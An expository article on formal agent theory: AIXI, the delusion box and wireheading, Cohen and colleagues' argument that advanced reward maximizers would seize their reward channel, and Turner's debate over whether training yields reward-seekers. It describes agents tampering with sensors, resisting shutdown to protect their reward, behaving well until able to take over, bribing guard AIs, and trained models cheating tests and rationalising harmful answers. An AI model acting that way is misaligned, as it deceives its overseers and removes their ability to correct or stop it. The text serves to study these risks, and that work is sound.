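# Reward maximizers, observation-utility agents and value learners in formal agent theory

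## Agents, histories and objectives

Formal agent theory is the mathematical study of decision makers that act in a world they do not fully understand. Theorists define an agent by its beliefs about the world, its available actions and the objective it maximizes. From these three, they can calculate what an objective would lead a very capable agent to do without building one.

Formal agent theory combines two older subjects. Sequential decision theory covers how to choose a series of actions when the probabilities of outcomes are known. Universal induction, a theory Ray Solomonoff developed from the 1960s, covers how to make predictions when those probabilities are unknown. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, used both to define an ideal agent called AIXI, which maximizes reward, a number it receives as part of its observation at each step. Since 2011 several researchers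 have kept most of AIXI's machinery but changed the objective. They worry that an agent maximizing a number it receives may find easier ways to raise that number than those its designers intended.

As a small test case, a household robot starts each day with a dirty room and a working camera. It can either clean, which works with probability 0.9, or cover the camera with a picture of a clean room, which leaves the room dirty. At the end of the day it receives a reward of 1 if the camera image shows a clean room, and 0 otherwise.

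| Action | Chance that the image shows a clean room | Expected reward | Chance that the room is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cover the camera | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the same beliefs and options, the robot covers the camera if it maximizes expected reward and cleans if it maximizes the chance of a clean room.

### Histories and beliefs

At each time step, the agent sends one action to its environment and gets one observation back. The record of everything so far is the history, written h. After two days, the robot's history might be (clean, image of a clean room, clean, image of a dirty room). Hutter treats the entire history as the agent's current situation, whereas most work on reinforcement learning (training by reward) uses some compact description of the present state. His approach is more general because it doesn't require the assumption that the latest observation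 contains everything that matters, but it is much less practical because no situation ever occurs twice.

The agent does not know which environment it is in. The theory models each candidate environment as a computer program q that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations. Before the first step, the agent gives each program a weight ρ(q), its prior belief that q is the true environment. A program is consistent with a history if it outputs exactly the observations in that history when given the actions in that history. The weight of a history, ρ(h), is the total weight of the programs consistent with it.

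The robot learns by eliminating programs that its observations contradict. Suppose it considers three programs, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and that after the first action the first two print an image of a clean room and the third prints an image of a dirty one. The robot expects the clean image with probability 3/4. If it sees the clean image, it rules out the third program and assigns the other two probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Each program here is deterministic, but the robot can still represent chance. If cleaning works nine times in ten, it spreads its weight over programs in which cleaning succeeds and programs in which cleaning fails.

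### How the agent values a history

Two more ingredients turn beliefs into choices. The utility function u assigns a number to each history. The horizon function w sets how much the agent cares, at the moment of planning, about utility at each later time. With these, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, and Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, write down nearly the same recursion. Lightly simplified, it is:

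```
v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)
v(h)  = w(|h|) · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)
```

Here ha is the history h followed by the action a, hao is ha followed by the observation o, and |h| is the number of steps in h. The first line defines the value of an action as the average value of the histories it could lead to, weighted by the probability of each observation. The second line defines the value of a history as its own weighted utility plus the value of the best next action. The agent takes the action with the highest v(ha). Because each line refers to the other, the calculation follows every possible future until w falls to zero, then works backward to the present.

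For the robot with one day left and reward as its utility, the first line gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 for cleaning and 1 for covering, as in the table. The recursion becomes useful when the robot has something to learn. Suppose it is unsure whether the picture would fool the camera, and assigns probability 0.5 to worlds where the trick always works and 0.5 to worlds where it never does. With one day left, covering is worth 0.5, so the robot cleans. With ten days left, it can try the trick on day one. If the trick works, the robot collects 10 over the ten days; otherwise it gets nothing on the first day and expects 8.1 from cleaning on the other nine. The average is 9.05, against 9 for cleaning throughout, so the robot tries the trick. (At nine days the two plans tie.) The formula has no separate reward for curiosity, so the agent explores when it expects the information to add more to its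 objective than it loses by taking the exploratory step.

The example also shows how much an agent's behavior depends on its horizon. In Hutter's chess illustration, reward comes only at the end of a won game, so an agent that looks one move ahead has no reason to prefer any move to another. The simplest fix is to ignore everything after a constant number of steps, m. Geometric discounting instead multiplies utility k steps away by γ^k, for some γ between 0 and 1. Both methods require choosing a time scale, and Hutter calls the horizon the only significant arbitrariness in AIXI.

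Weighting all of an endless future equally does not remove the choice, because some problems then have no sensible answer. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent that works for s consecutive days earns s² days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. An agent that lives 110 days does best by working for 10 and resting for 100. An agent that lives forever can always do better by working a little longer first, so it never takes the holiday and earns no reward.

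### AIXI

AIXI is the agent that this scheme yields from a particular prior and utility function. The prior, called the universal prior, gives each program q the weight 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length in bits. Every computable environment gets some weight, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, which formalizes Occam's razor. The utility of a history is its latest reward, u(h) = r. Summing this utility over the horizon makes AIXI a reward maximizer, an agent that picks actions to maximize the expected sum of its future rewards.

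Reward is attractive for a theory meant to cover every task because the designer does not have to write down a utility function. Hutter observes that, except in special cases, nobody knows in advance what environment an artificial agent will face or what utility function it should have. He writes that humans will eventually be part of the agent's environment, and that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Humans can do this by giving the agent numerical rewards as it acts.

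AIXI is optimal in the narrow sense that it earns at least as much expected reward as any other agent when one averages over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) points out that neither AIXI nor any other agent can earn the most in every environment. Hutter gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, taking action 0 first leads to reward 1 forever and taking action 1 first leads to reward 0 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Whatever an agent does first, it gets reward 0 forever in one of the two worlds. The average also depends on the weights, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews a result showing that a badly chosen universal prior can stop AIXI from ever acting optimally.

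No computer can run AIXI. Finding the programs consistent with a history would mean running all of them, including those that never finish, so *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents it as a formal definition more than an algorithm. Algorithms that approximate it exist, but Genewein and colleagues still judge them impractical. This matters less for comparing objectives. Ring and Orseau assume an incomputable agent on purpose, because only such an agent can be guaranteed to find the best strategy. If that agent covers its camera, the cause cannot be poor planning or too little data, so it must lie in the objective or, in some cases, the prior.

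### Changing only the objective

In the recursion, u need not be a reward. Ring and Orseau use this to define four agents that share one formula and "differ only by their utility and horizon functions". The reinforcement-learning agent has AIXI's objective. The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 at the moment its observations satisfy some fixed condition. The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The knowledge-seeking agent gets more utility as it rules out more candidate environments.

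Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that AIXI's construction still yields an optimal policy if the sum of rewards is replaced with any continuous utility function over histories. A utility function is continuous if, once a long enough stretch of history is fixed, whatever comes after can change the utility only slightly. Without continuity, an optimal policy may not exist. In their example, an agent can press a button once, for a reward of 1 − 1/t if it presses at step t. The agent should press at some point, but waiting one more step always gives a higher reward, so no policy is optimal.

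Wyeth and Hutter also had to consider histories that end. Some programs in the universal prior stop printing observations partway through, so a general utility function may have to assign a value to a finite history. One interpretation is that the agent has died. Suppose action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance each time of killing the agent before the reward arrives. If the weight on reward halves at each step, always choosing the safe action has value 1 and always choosing the risky one has value 2/3. This issue is easy to miss with a reward maximizer, because it seems natural to add nothing after death, when no more reward arrives. With other objectives, the designer has to decide how to value a history that ends early.

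Each of these agents has a utility function that takes a history and returns a number, and the agents differ in which parts of the history that number depends on, and how. A reward maximizer's utility at each step depends on a single entry in the latest observation. The goal-seeking agent's utility depends on all the observations but none of the actions. Suppose that on one day the robot cleans and sees a clean room, and on another it covers the camera and sees a clean room. The observations are identical, so a utility function of observations alone must score the two days the same. A utility function that also depends on the actions can score them differently, because the history records what the robot did. Hibbard's proposal goes further and computes utility from a model of the world that the agent infers from its actions and observations. For the robot, utility would then depend on its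 best estimate of whether the floor is clean.

### The agent outside its world

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one, and the environment writes its replies on the other. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access. This setup assumes, as most decision theory does without comment, that the agent stands outside the world it acts on and interacts with it only through fixed channels.

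*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that arise without this assumption, illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen and holds the controller, and nothing in the game can directly alter his mind. Emmy is playing real life, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it, and parts of her can change or break. AIXI is like Alexei, and its theory depends on the assumption. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that Bayesian agents of this kind typically function well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable, but AIXI itself is not, so they don't include a world that contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that can reason about worlds containing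 agents like themselves.

A real robot is like Emmy, because its camera, the circuit that turns images into reward and the memory that holds its program are all objects in the house. Ring and Orseau call the usual separation between agent and environment "unrealistic" and remove it in stages, some of which change the mathematics more than others. Giving the agent control over its own inputs changes none of it. They model this control with the delusion box, a device that can rewrite observations before the agent receives them. A world in which some action makes the image look clean is one more program, and AIXI gives it weight like any other. But the formula's informal interpretation, in which someone at the other end of the channel inspects the room and sends back an honest verdict, no longer holds.

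The second stage, in which the environment can read and write the agent's program, does change the formula. The recursion values a history by assuming that the best action is taken at every later step, which is correct only if an agent with the same objective is still there to choose it. Ring and Orseau therefore replace the best action with the action that the agent's code at that step would take. An agent planning with this version has to count changes to its own program among the consequences of its actions.

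## Reward maximizers and the delusion box

The household robot covered its camera because it valued a clean room only as a way of getting reward. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, makes this point about reinforcement learning in general. His criticism relies on the difference between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they lead to something else. In the real world, he argues, reinforcement learning can only define "agents whose goal is to maximize expected rewards". Such an agent's only final goal is observed reward. A clean room or a satisfied owner is a means to that goal, and the agent will abandon either one if it finds a better way to get reward.

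Giving out the reward more carefully doesn't change this. If the owner replaces the camera with her own inspection, the robot's final goal is still reward, and it now has a reason to mislead her. *Embedded Agency* describes a general pattern in which designers can try many ways to stop an advanced reinforcement learner from seizing its reward signal, and the agent keeps working against each one. With a weak agent the problem may never show, because honest work is the only way it can find to get reward. Dewey is concerned with much stronger agents, the very intelligent machines that repeatedly improve themselves in I. J. Good's theory of an intelligence explosion. He concludes that such agents, if based on reinforcement learning, would "often work at cross-purposes to us".

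Researchers call this kind of takeover wireheading, a name that goes back to experiments on rats. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains, and the rats pressed a lever over and over to switch on the current. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites the experiment in its discussion of wireheading.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as one part of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a reward that fails to capture what its designers intended. As an example of the broader problem, Ring and Orseau describe a robot that is meant to explore but is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. It soon finds that driving in circles is optimal. Its sensors work correctly, so the designers could fix the problem by measuring something better. A wireheading robot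 interferes with the measurement itself, and it can interfere with a better one too.

### How the delusion box works

Ring and Orseau's delusion box can stand for anything from a picture over a camera to a hack of the hardware that issues reward. To define it, they split the agent's environment into two parts. The inner environment is the world the designers care about, and it produces an observation oᵉ at each step. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent. It runs a program d on the observation and passes on the result:

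```
a = ⟨d, aᵉ⟩      the agent's action: a program for the box, and an ordinary action
o = d(oᵉ)        what the agent receives
```

At the start, d passes every observation through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts, so it has to discover the box as it would anything else. Ring and Orseau also make the large simplifying assumption that the inner environment cannot read d. In the household example, nobody can tell that the robot has altered its own camera image, so nobody can punish it for doing so.

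With the box, a reward maximizer can replace its reward with 1, the highest possible value, at every step. If it knew for certain that the box existed, it would obviously do this, as long as it was earning less than 1 without it. The harder case is an agent that only suspects there is a box. Let P be the probability it gives to a box existing, and r the average reward it expects if a box exists and it doesn't use it. Ring and Orseau compare the two options:

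```
use the box:      value > P · 1
don't use it:     value < P · r + (1 − P) · 1  =  1 − P(1 − r)
```

In the first line, the agent gets 1 if the box exists, and the line ignores whatever it might get if the box doesn't exist. In the second line, the agent gets r if the box exists, and the line generously assumes that it gets the maximum of 1 if there is no box. Both lines therefore understate the case for the box. Even so, the agent must use the box once P > 1 − P(1 − r), which rearranges to:

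```
P > 1 / (2 − r)
```

If the agent's average reward without the box is 0.5, it will use the box by the time it is 67% confident that the box exists (1/1.5 = 0.67). If its average reward is 0.9, the figure rises to 91% (1/1.1 = 0.91), because it has less to gain from the box.

These figures are upper limits, and a real threshold could be much lower. Suppose the agent can try the box once. If the box works, the agent gets 1 at every remaining step. If it doesn't, the agent gets nothing on that step, learns there is no box and goes back to getting r per step. With m steps left, trying the box gives a higher expected total reward when P > r / (m − (m − 1)r).

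| Average reward without the box | Ring and Orseau's limit | One trial, 10 steps left | One trial, 100 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.08 |

An agent with a long future can expect to gain from looking for a delusion box even if it thinks the box probably doesn't exist. The exact numbers depend on how much reward the agent loses in a failed attempt, but a longer horizon always makes a one-time loss easier to recover.

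Ring and Orseau assume that their agent has already explored its environment and that its estimate of P is high enough for the derivation to work. An agent that never explores might never suspect that the box exists. The result is therefore that a reward maximizer will tamper with its reward if it becomes confident enough that it has found a way to do so. Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement, would not avoid the box either, because using the box is an improvement by the agent's own standard.

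*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, includes a small version of this choice. The agent moves around a grid of tiles, and one tile lets it modify its sensors so that every reward reads as the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely, about 10^16. This is far more than the agent could earn by following the rules. The designers built the demo to illustrate wireheading, so it is little evidence of how often such an opportunity would arise elsewhere.

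### Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents

Agents that don't receive a reward can have the same problem. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent can collect its utility of 1 only once, and this utility halves with each step of delay. Suppose the goal is to see three images of a clean room in a row, and cleaning the room would take ten steps. If the box exists, the agent can program it to display the three images immediately. If P is the probability that the box exists, using it has a value of at least P × 2⁻³, compared with at most 2⁻¹⁰ for cleaning the room, so the agent uses the box when P is above 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.

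In general, the threshold is 2^(f − r), where f is the length of the shortest fake and r is the number of steps the real work takes. The agent has a reason to use the box because the fake is quicker. If the real work took only three steps, the threshold would be 1, and by this argument the agent would have no reason to use the box. The fake also works only because this agent's utility doesn't depend on its actions.

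While the prediction-seeking agent is learning which world it is in, each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining weight on candidate worlds. The agent therefore needs about −log₂ ρ mistakes to settle on a hypothesis with prior weight ρ. If worlds containing a delusion box have a combined weight of 1/8, the agent needs about three mistakes to become confident that it is in one of them. If its actual world has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, it needs about a thousand mistakes to identify that world exactly. It learns that there is a box long before it learns how everything else works. It can then program the box to output something trivial, such as an endless string of zeros, and never make another mistake.

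Ring and Orseau compare the reward maximizer to a human drug user, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and to perceive the world. It only has to overwrite one number, its reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can't perceive the world while they use the box. Of the four agents in the paper, only the knowledge-seeking agent doesn't use the box constantly.

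### Why survival becomes the only task

Ring and Orseau next let the environment overwrite the agent's program, so the agent now has something to lose. They also define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step where its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that a reward maximizer with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent.

They show this for a special case with only two possible programs: the original reward maximizer and what they call the "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. As long as the original program is running, it acts optimally by setting the box to 1, so its reward is 1. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0. The agent gets a reward of 1 exactly when its program is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. Both agents also have the same horizon, so the same behavior is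 best for both.

This explains why an agent with unlimited reward might keep acting. It no longer needs to earn reward, but it has to prevent events that would stop the supply, and it can still plan for them. Ring and Orseau assume that the true reward and all other information from the inner environment can still reach the agent alongside the fake reward. Otherwise, the reward maximizer would be as unable to observe the inner environment as the other two agents.

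The argument depends heavily on what the simpleton, the replacement program, does. If it instead left the box set to 1, the reward would keep arriving after the original agent was gone. The original agent's planning formula would count that reward, so the agent would have no reason to resist the change. The equivalence therefore holds when losing control means losing reward. That is an assumption about the world, though a plausible one if people would repair the sensor after shutting the agent down. Ring and Orseau's argument also covers only an agent that already knows its environment. They say it is "reasonable to assume" that a learning agent will behave similarly and match it in the limit, but they don't prove it.

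A survival agent can still misjudge danger. Ring and Orseau describe a world that appears to delete the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, and then restore it. Once a survival agent thinks this is likely enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it will never find out if the action has become harmless or even useful.

The other two agents face a harder trade-off. A goal-seeking agent could first find or create a safe place, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. It might instead pursue the goal honestly, or use the box because pursuing the goal honestly is dangerous. To live longer, a prediction-seeking agent needs information about threats, but it makes prediction errors when it takes in that information. Ring and Orseau think it would probably still find the box appealing.

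Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems with proofs, though they give proofs where they can. The reward threshold follows from a short, easily checked calculation. The claims about goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents under threat are much less rigorous, and the general claim about survival is between the two in rigor.

### The world or the signal

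Ring and Orseau give their agent a high probability that the box exists and ask what it would do. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a capable agent would investigate such a possibility on its own. They also drop the assumption that nobody can notice the tampering, which makes their conclusion much worse for humans. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, had already warned that reinforcement learning gives agents an incentive to gain power so they can intervene in their own reward.

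Their main example is a magic box, unrelated to the delusion box, that displays a number between 0 and 1 reporting how good the world is. The designers point a camera at the display, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The box is always accurate because the example is designed to remove the problem of deciding what to reward.

After a while, the agent has two explanations for its past rewards, which Cohen calls the distal model and the proximal model. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it equals the number that the camera sees. Both models fit every past reward as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. But an agent that trusts the distal model tries to improve the world, while one that trusts the proximal model tries to control what the camera sees.

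The agent can find out which model is right by putting a piece of paper in front of the camera. If the box displays 0.6 and the paper has 0.9 written on it, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9, so the distal model is false as an account of its rewards. The agent's program has no access to what its designers meant, only to the number that arrived. Cohen and colleagues write in their abstract that the agent can never separate "the message from the referent", meaning the signal from the thing it is supposed to report. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied its designers, and no observation can refute that.

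In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter write that the agent would then keep trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people could interfere with the camera, and the agent could always use more energy to reduce these risks. It would therefore compete with humans for all the usable energy on Earth, and Cohen and Hutter argue that the humans would lose.

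In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a host asks why the agent wouldn't just edit its own reward in memory, which seems easier than taking over the world. Cohen replies that the edit might work for a day, until people noticed and shut the agent down. An agent that cares about the long run would also have to stop them. This is close to Ring and Orseau's survival result, with humans as the threat to the program.

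The agent's pursuit of energy also depends on strict maximization. Cohen's example is an agent that can raise its chance of getting maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. The improvement is less than one part in a million, but the agent has no other use for its resources. If its objective included even a small penalty for energy, it would stop sooner, though Cohen says it is unclear how to build in such a penalty.

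Quantilization, one of the alternatives the paper discusses, weakens the maximization instead. A quantilizer imitates a person, conditional on that person performing better than they do, say, 90% of the time. In principle it never does anything a human wouldn't do. Cohen worries that a good imitator is never completely sure what a human would do. If it gives strange actions a one-in-a-million chance, and the designers ask for one-in-a-trillion performance, the quantilizer could take those actions.

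### The six assumptions and their weak points

Cohen says the conclusion follows only if six assumptions hold, and on the Hear This Idea podcast he gives exceptions to several of them.

The argument first assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as humans do, including hypotheses about where reward comes from. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to use the early rounds to work out what scores points. The best objection is that a system can become good at earning reward without representing reward, just as people mostly don't think about their genetic fitness. Cohen accepts this for narrow tasks but thinks general ability in new situations requires reasoning about the goal while acting. Whether training produces agents that care about reward at all is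 a separate dispute.

The agent also has to plan rationally under uncertainty and understand the value of information. Otherwise, it might notice both models of reward and never test them. Cohen himself has designed an agent that violates this assumption. He expects normal progress to produce rational planners, but designers could choose an alternative, such as a pessimistic agent. This agent considers many plausible models of the world and judges each action by the worst outcome they predict. It has never covered the camera before, so some model will predict that doing so ends badly. When every option looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act for it. Cohen thinks such an agent could still outperform humans, depending on how pessimistic its designers make it.

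The argument also assumes that the agent does not consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one from the start. This assumption is the most likely to fail in ordinary cases. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler theory than one involving Earth, a computer and a physical process that scores the game. Cohen agrees that a chess agent would never bother with the second theory. One of the hosts suggests strengthening the preference for the distal model by covering the camera during training and marking those rewards as invalid. Cohen replies that the proximal model can adapt by defining reward as what the camera sees when nobody has marked it invalid. But each such change makes the proximal model more complicated and so less likely, and he would like researchers to study whether enough of them could rule it out.

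Long horizons make this harder. Suppose the proximal model takes 20 more bits to describe than the distal model, so an agent with a universal prior considers it about a million times less likely. If a test forfeits one step's full reward, and successful tampering would gain 0.1 per step, the test is worthwhile once the agent has about ten million steps ahead of it, or about four months at one step per second. An agent that plans over years therefore needs a very strong preference for the distal model to keep it from running the test.

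The fourth assumption is that the agent would lose little reward by testing. Cohen thinks this is usually true of a clever agent with many possible actions. It would not be true of a myopic agent, which cares only about the next few rewards, because any experiment would use up much of the time it cares about. Myopia also removes most of the motive for a takeover, although Cohen warns that an agent meant to stop caring after an hour might break the clock. A more general objection is that people may be watching. Cohen argues that humans would shut down an agent they caught tampering, and this should also apply to an agent caught testing with the piece of paper in front of the camera. The agent would lose little only if nobody noticed the test or it looked innocent.

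The fifth assumption is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably gain enough power to secure its reward. The hosts object that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen makes an exception for physical isolation, and proposes sealing the agent in a room with a human operator who reads its text output and gives it rewards. The agent cares only about reward received before the operator leaves, and if information seems about to leak, the episode ends early. The agent might still manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards, but Cohen says it would have no reason to influence anything that happens afterwards. He thinks such a room could probably be secure against an arbitrarily advanced agent if the engineering is right.

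Cohen also doubts that a milder version of the argument works for moderately capable agents. If an agent can't take over, tampering gets it shut down, which reduces its long-term reward. So the same agent could behave well until it is strong enough to take over, and then behave badly. Good behavior from a weaker version would then be little evidence about a stronger one.

Finally, the argument assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible. The assumption is hard to deny in this form, so the natural objection is that humans could use other AI systems as guards. Cohen replies that if the guards are also reward maximizers, the advanced agent could offer to secure maximal reward for them forever, and they would have no reason to refuse. When a host suggests rewarding one agent for stopping another, Cohen calls the arrangement unstable because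 any lasting advantage for either side would end it.

The reply works only against guards that share the flaw. A guard trained to imitate humans has no reward to secure, so the offer wouldn't sway it, and imitation learning is the approach Cohen says he would most like developers to stick with. He argues that such guards wouldn't matter strategically because they wouldn't be much more advanced than humans. That may be true in a contest with an agent already far ahead, but it doesn't settle whether the guards could stop anyone from building such an agent.

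## Whether training on reward produces an agent that wants reward

AIXI and the agents in Ring and Orseau's paper maximize reward because theorists defined them that way. To build an AI system, engineers instead start with a neural network, let it act, score what it does and use the score to adjust the network's parameters. Cohen and colleagues' argument applies to such a system only if training leaves it pursuing reward, and the definition of a reward maximizer doesn't show that it will.

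In one common family of methods, policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the network outputs a probability for each action. After each attempt, the algorithm makes the chosen action more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed. Suppose the household robot has a single adjustable parameter θ, and cleans with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise covers the camera. With a learning rate α and a reward r, the simplest version of the update is:

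```
after cleaning:             θ ← θ + α · r · (1 − p)
after covering the camera:  θ ← θ − α · r · p
```

Reward appears only as a multiplier on the change in θ. The robot doesn't calculate expected reward or compare its options, and it may have no representation of reward at all. If it starts out equally likely to clean or cover the camera, it will often cover it, and training will on average push it toward covering, because covering always earns 1 and cleaning earns 0.9 on average. If it starts with a one-in-a-million chance of covering, the chance that it covers the camera even once in a thousand days is at most about 0.1%. Training then almost certainly produces a robot that cleans, whereas a reward maximizer that understood the camera would cover it on the first day.

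Even a robot that has learned to cover its camera may not want reward. Suppose the engineers tell it that its reward now comes from a dirt sensor in the floor. A reward maximizer would immediately stop covering the camera, but a robot acting from a trained habit would continue until further training changed its behavior.

### Turner's argument

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target of systems trained on reward. He called an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He limited his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't plan with an explicit model of the environment.

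Turner's argument starts from the update rule, under which reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can, its network is mostly processing trash and cans when the reward arrives, so the update strengthens that processing. The update would also strengthen thoughts about the button if the robot had any and they influenced its choice, but Turner saw no reason to expect such thoughts. If the robot always worked in a blue room, blue walls would accompany every reward, but nobody would expect the robot to start wanting blue walls.

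On this view, the robot develops goals about trash before it develops any about reward. By the time it understands the button, those goals give it a reason not to press the button. Pressing would reinforce button-pressing, and the robot can predict that it would then put away less trash. Turner thinks people usually avoid taking over their own reward because they too have come to care about other things, which they would lose.

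Turner also answers two arguments for the opposite conclusion. The first relies on theorems that reinforcement learning converges to the reward-maximizing policy. Those theorems require conditions such as trying every action, and an agent in the real world that tried everything would soon destroy itself. The second is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce systems that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans, who mostly don't pursue it. Selection for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training gives no advantage to wanting reward over wanting the goal or wanting red things.

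Turner agrees that AIXI would take over its reward channel. He doesn't think AIXI is what trained systems become as they get more capable.

### Planning, variety and knowledge of reward

The most direct objection appears in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, where the pseudonymous writer gwern argued that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. In his view, model-free methods are a fallback for when nothing smarter is available. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, searches through possible moves before choosing one. An agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted reward fits the formal definition of a reward maximizer, however it came to be. Turner conceded much of this by restricting his claim to model-free methods, though he doubted that search guided by a neural network would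 be enough to produce a reward optimizer. Even a planning agent has a reason to tamper only if it has learned something like Cohen's proximal model of reward rather than the distal one.

The most important objection for language models concerns the variety of their training. Training on many different tasks reinforces an interest in sonnets only when the task is to write one, but it can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output, rewards on every task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call tracking the grader "a reliable strategy" for getting high reward under almost any reward function. They also expect the habit to be hard to train away, because a policy that correctly predicts what the grader rewards scores highly, leaving training nothing to penalize. Ngo,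 Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, had already warned that very capable systems could learn to act deceptively to get more reward. Turner had acknowledged that varied tasks could have this effect, but pointed out that such training also reinforces doing the tasks themselves.

Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models may imitate the reward-seeking AIs they have read about. His original argument also assumed that a system early in reinforcement learning would not know what reward is. A language model has already read a great deal about reward, graders and AI training, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts that are already there. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce reward optimization spontaneously.

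He has also proposed a test that could prove him wrong. Given a clear choice, the system would have to prefer, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, getting more reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. It would have to learn this from standard training, without instructions to maximize reward. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for example by editing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

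Saying that a model wants reward is a much stronger claim than most reports of "reward hacking" make. A model can exploit a flawed score without knowing that a scorer exists. It can also pay attention to the grader and adjust its behavior without caring about reward for its own sake. Recent evidence is strong that models exploit flawed scores and substantial that they attend to the grader, but it doesn't establish that any model values the reward signal itself.

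### Exploiting a flawed score

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, in coding environments where cheating could earn reward. They then gave it programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. The rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38% on one set of these tasks, but only slightly on two other benchmarks. This shows that training taught the model to exploit flawed scores, but not whether the model thought about the grader or cared about reward, because a habit of writing code that satisfies the tests would give the same result.

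The experiment also bears on Turner's claim that a system would protect its existing goals. Before this training, the researchers trained some copies of the model to follow a short set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. These copies still learned to cheat on the coding tasks, though they cheated less than the original model on short text tasks unlike those in training.

In a companion experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as math problems. Halfway through training, the models with rules gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model, but by the end the rates were about the same. The models with rules argued that the rules didn't apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful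 answers. Training changed the models' behavior, but their reasoning still referred to the rules.

Turner's argument about self-protection concerns a system that can foresee how reward will change it and avoid situations that would cause those changes. A small model in a training program has little opportunity to do this. The result is therefore weak evidence against his argument as it applies to more capable systems, but it shows that training a model to hold a rule doesn't guarantee the model will keep it when rewarded for breaking it.

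Training a model to cheat can also change its behavior on unrelated tests. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that it could make models more broadly misaligned, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) replicates the effect in a simple open-source environment, with results averaged over four or five training runs per condition. Inoculation prompting reduced the effect. This method permits or asks for the cheating in the training prompt, so that the model doesn't learn it as a violation. Training the model beforehand on synthetic documents was meant to give the same protection but did not, even though tests suggested that the model had absorbed the intended belief.

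These models also exploit a flawed score, this time with side effects. Inoculation prompting changes what the cheating means in context, which fits Turner's view that an update strengthens both an action and the reasoning behind it. The models need not value reward to produce this result.

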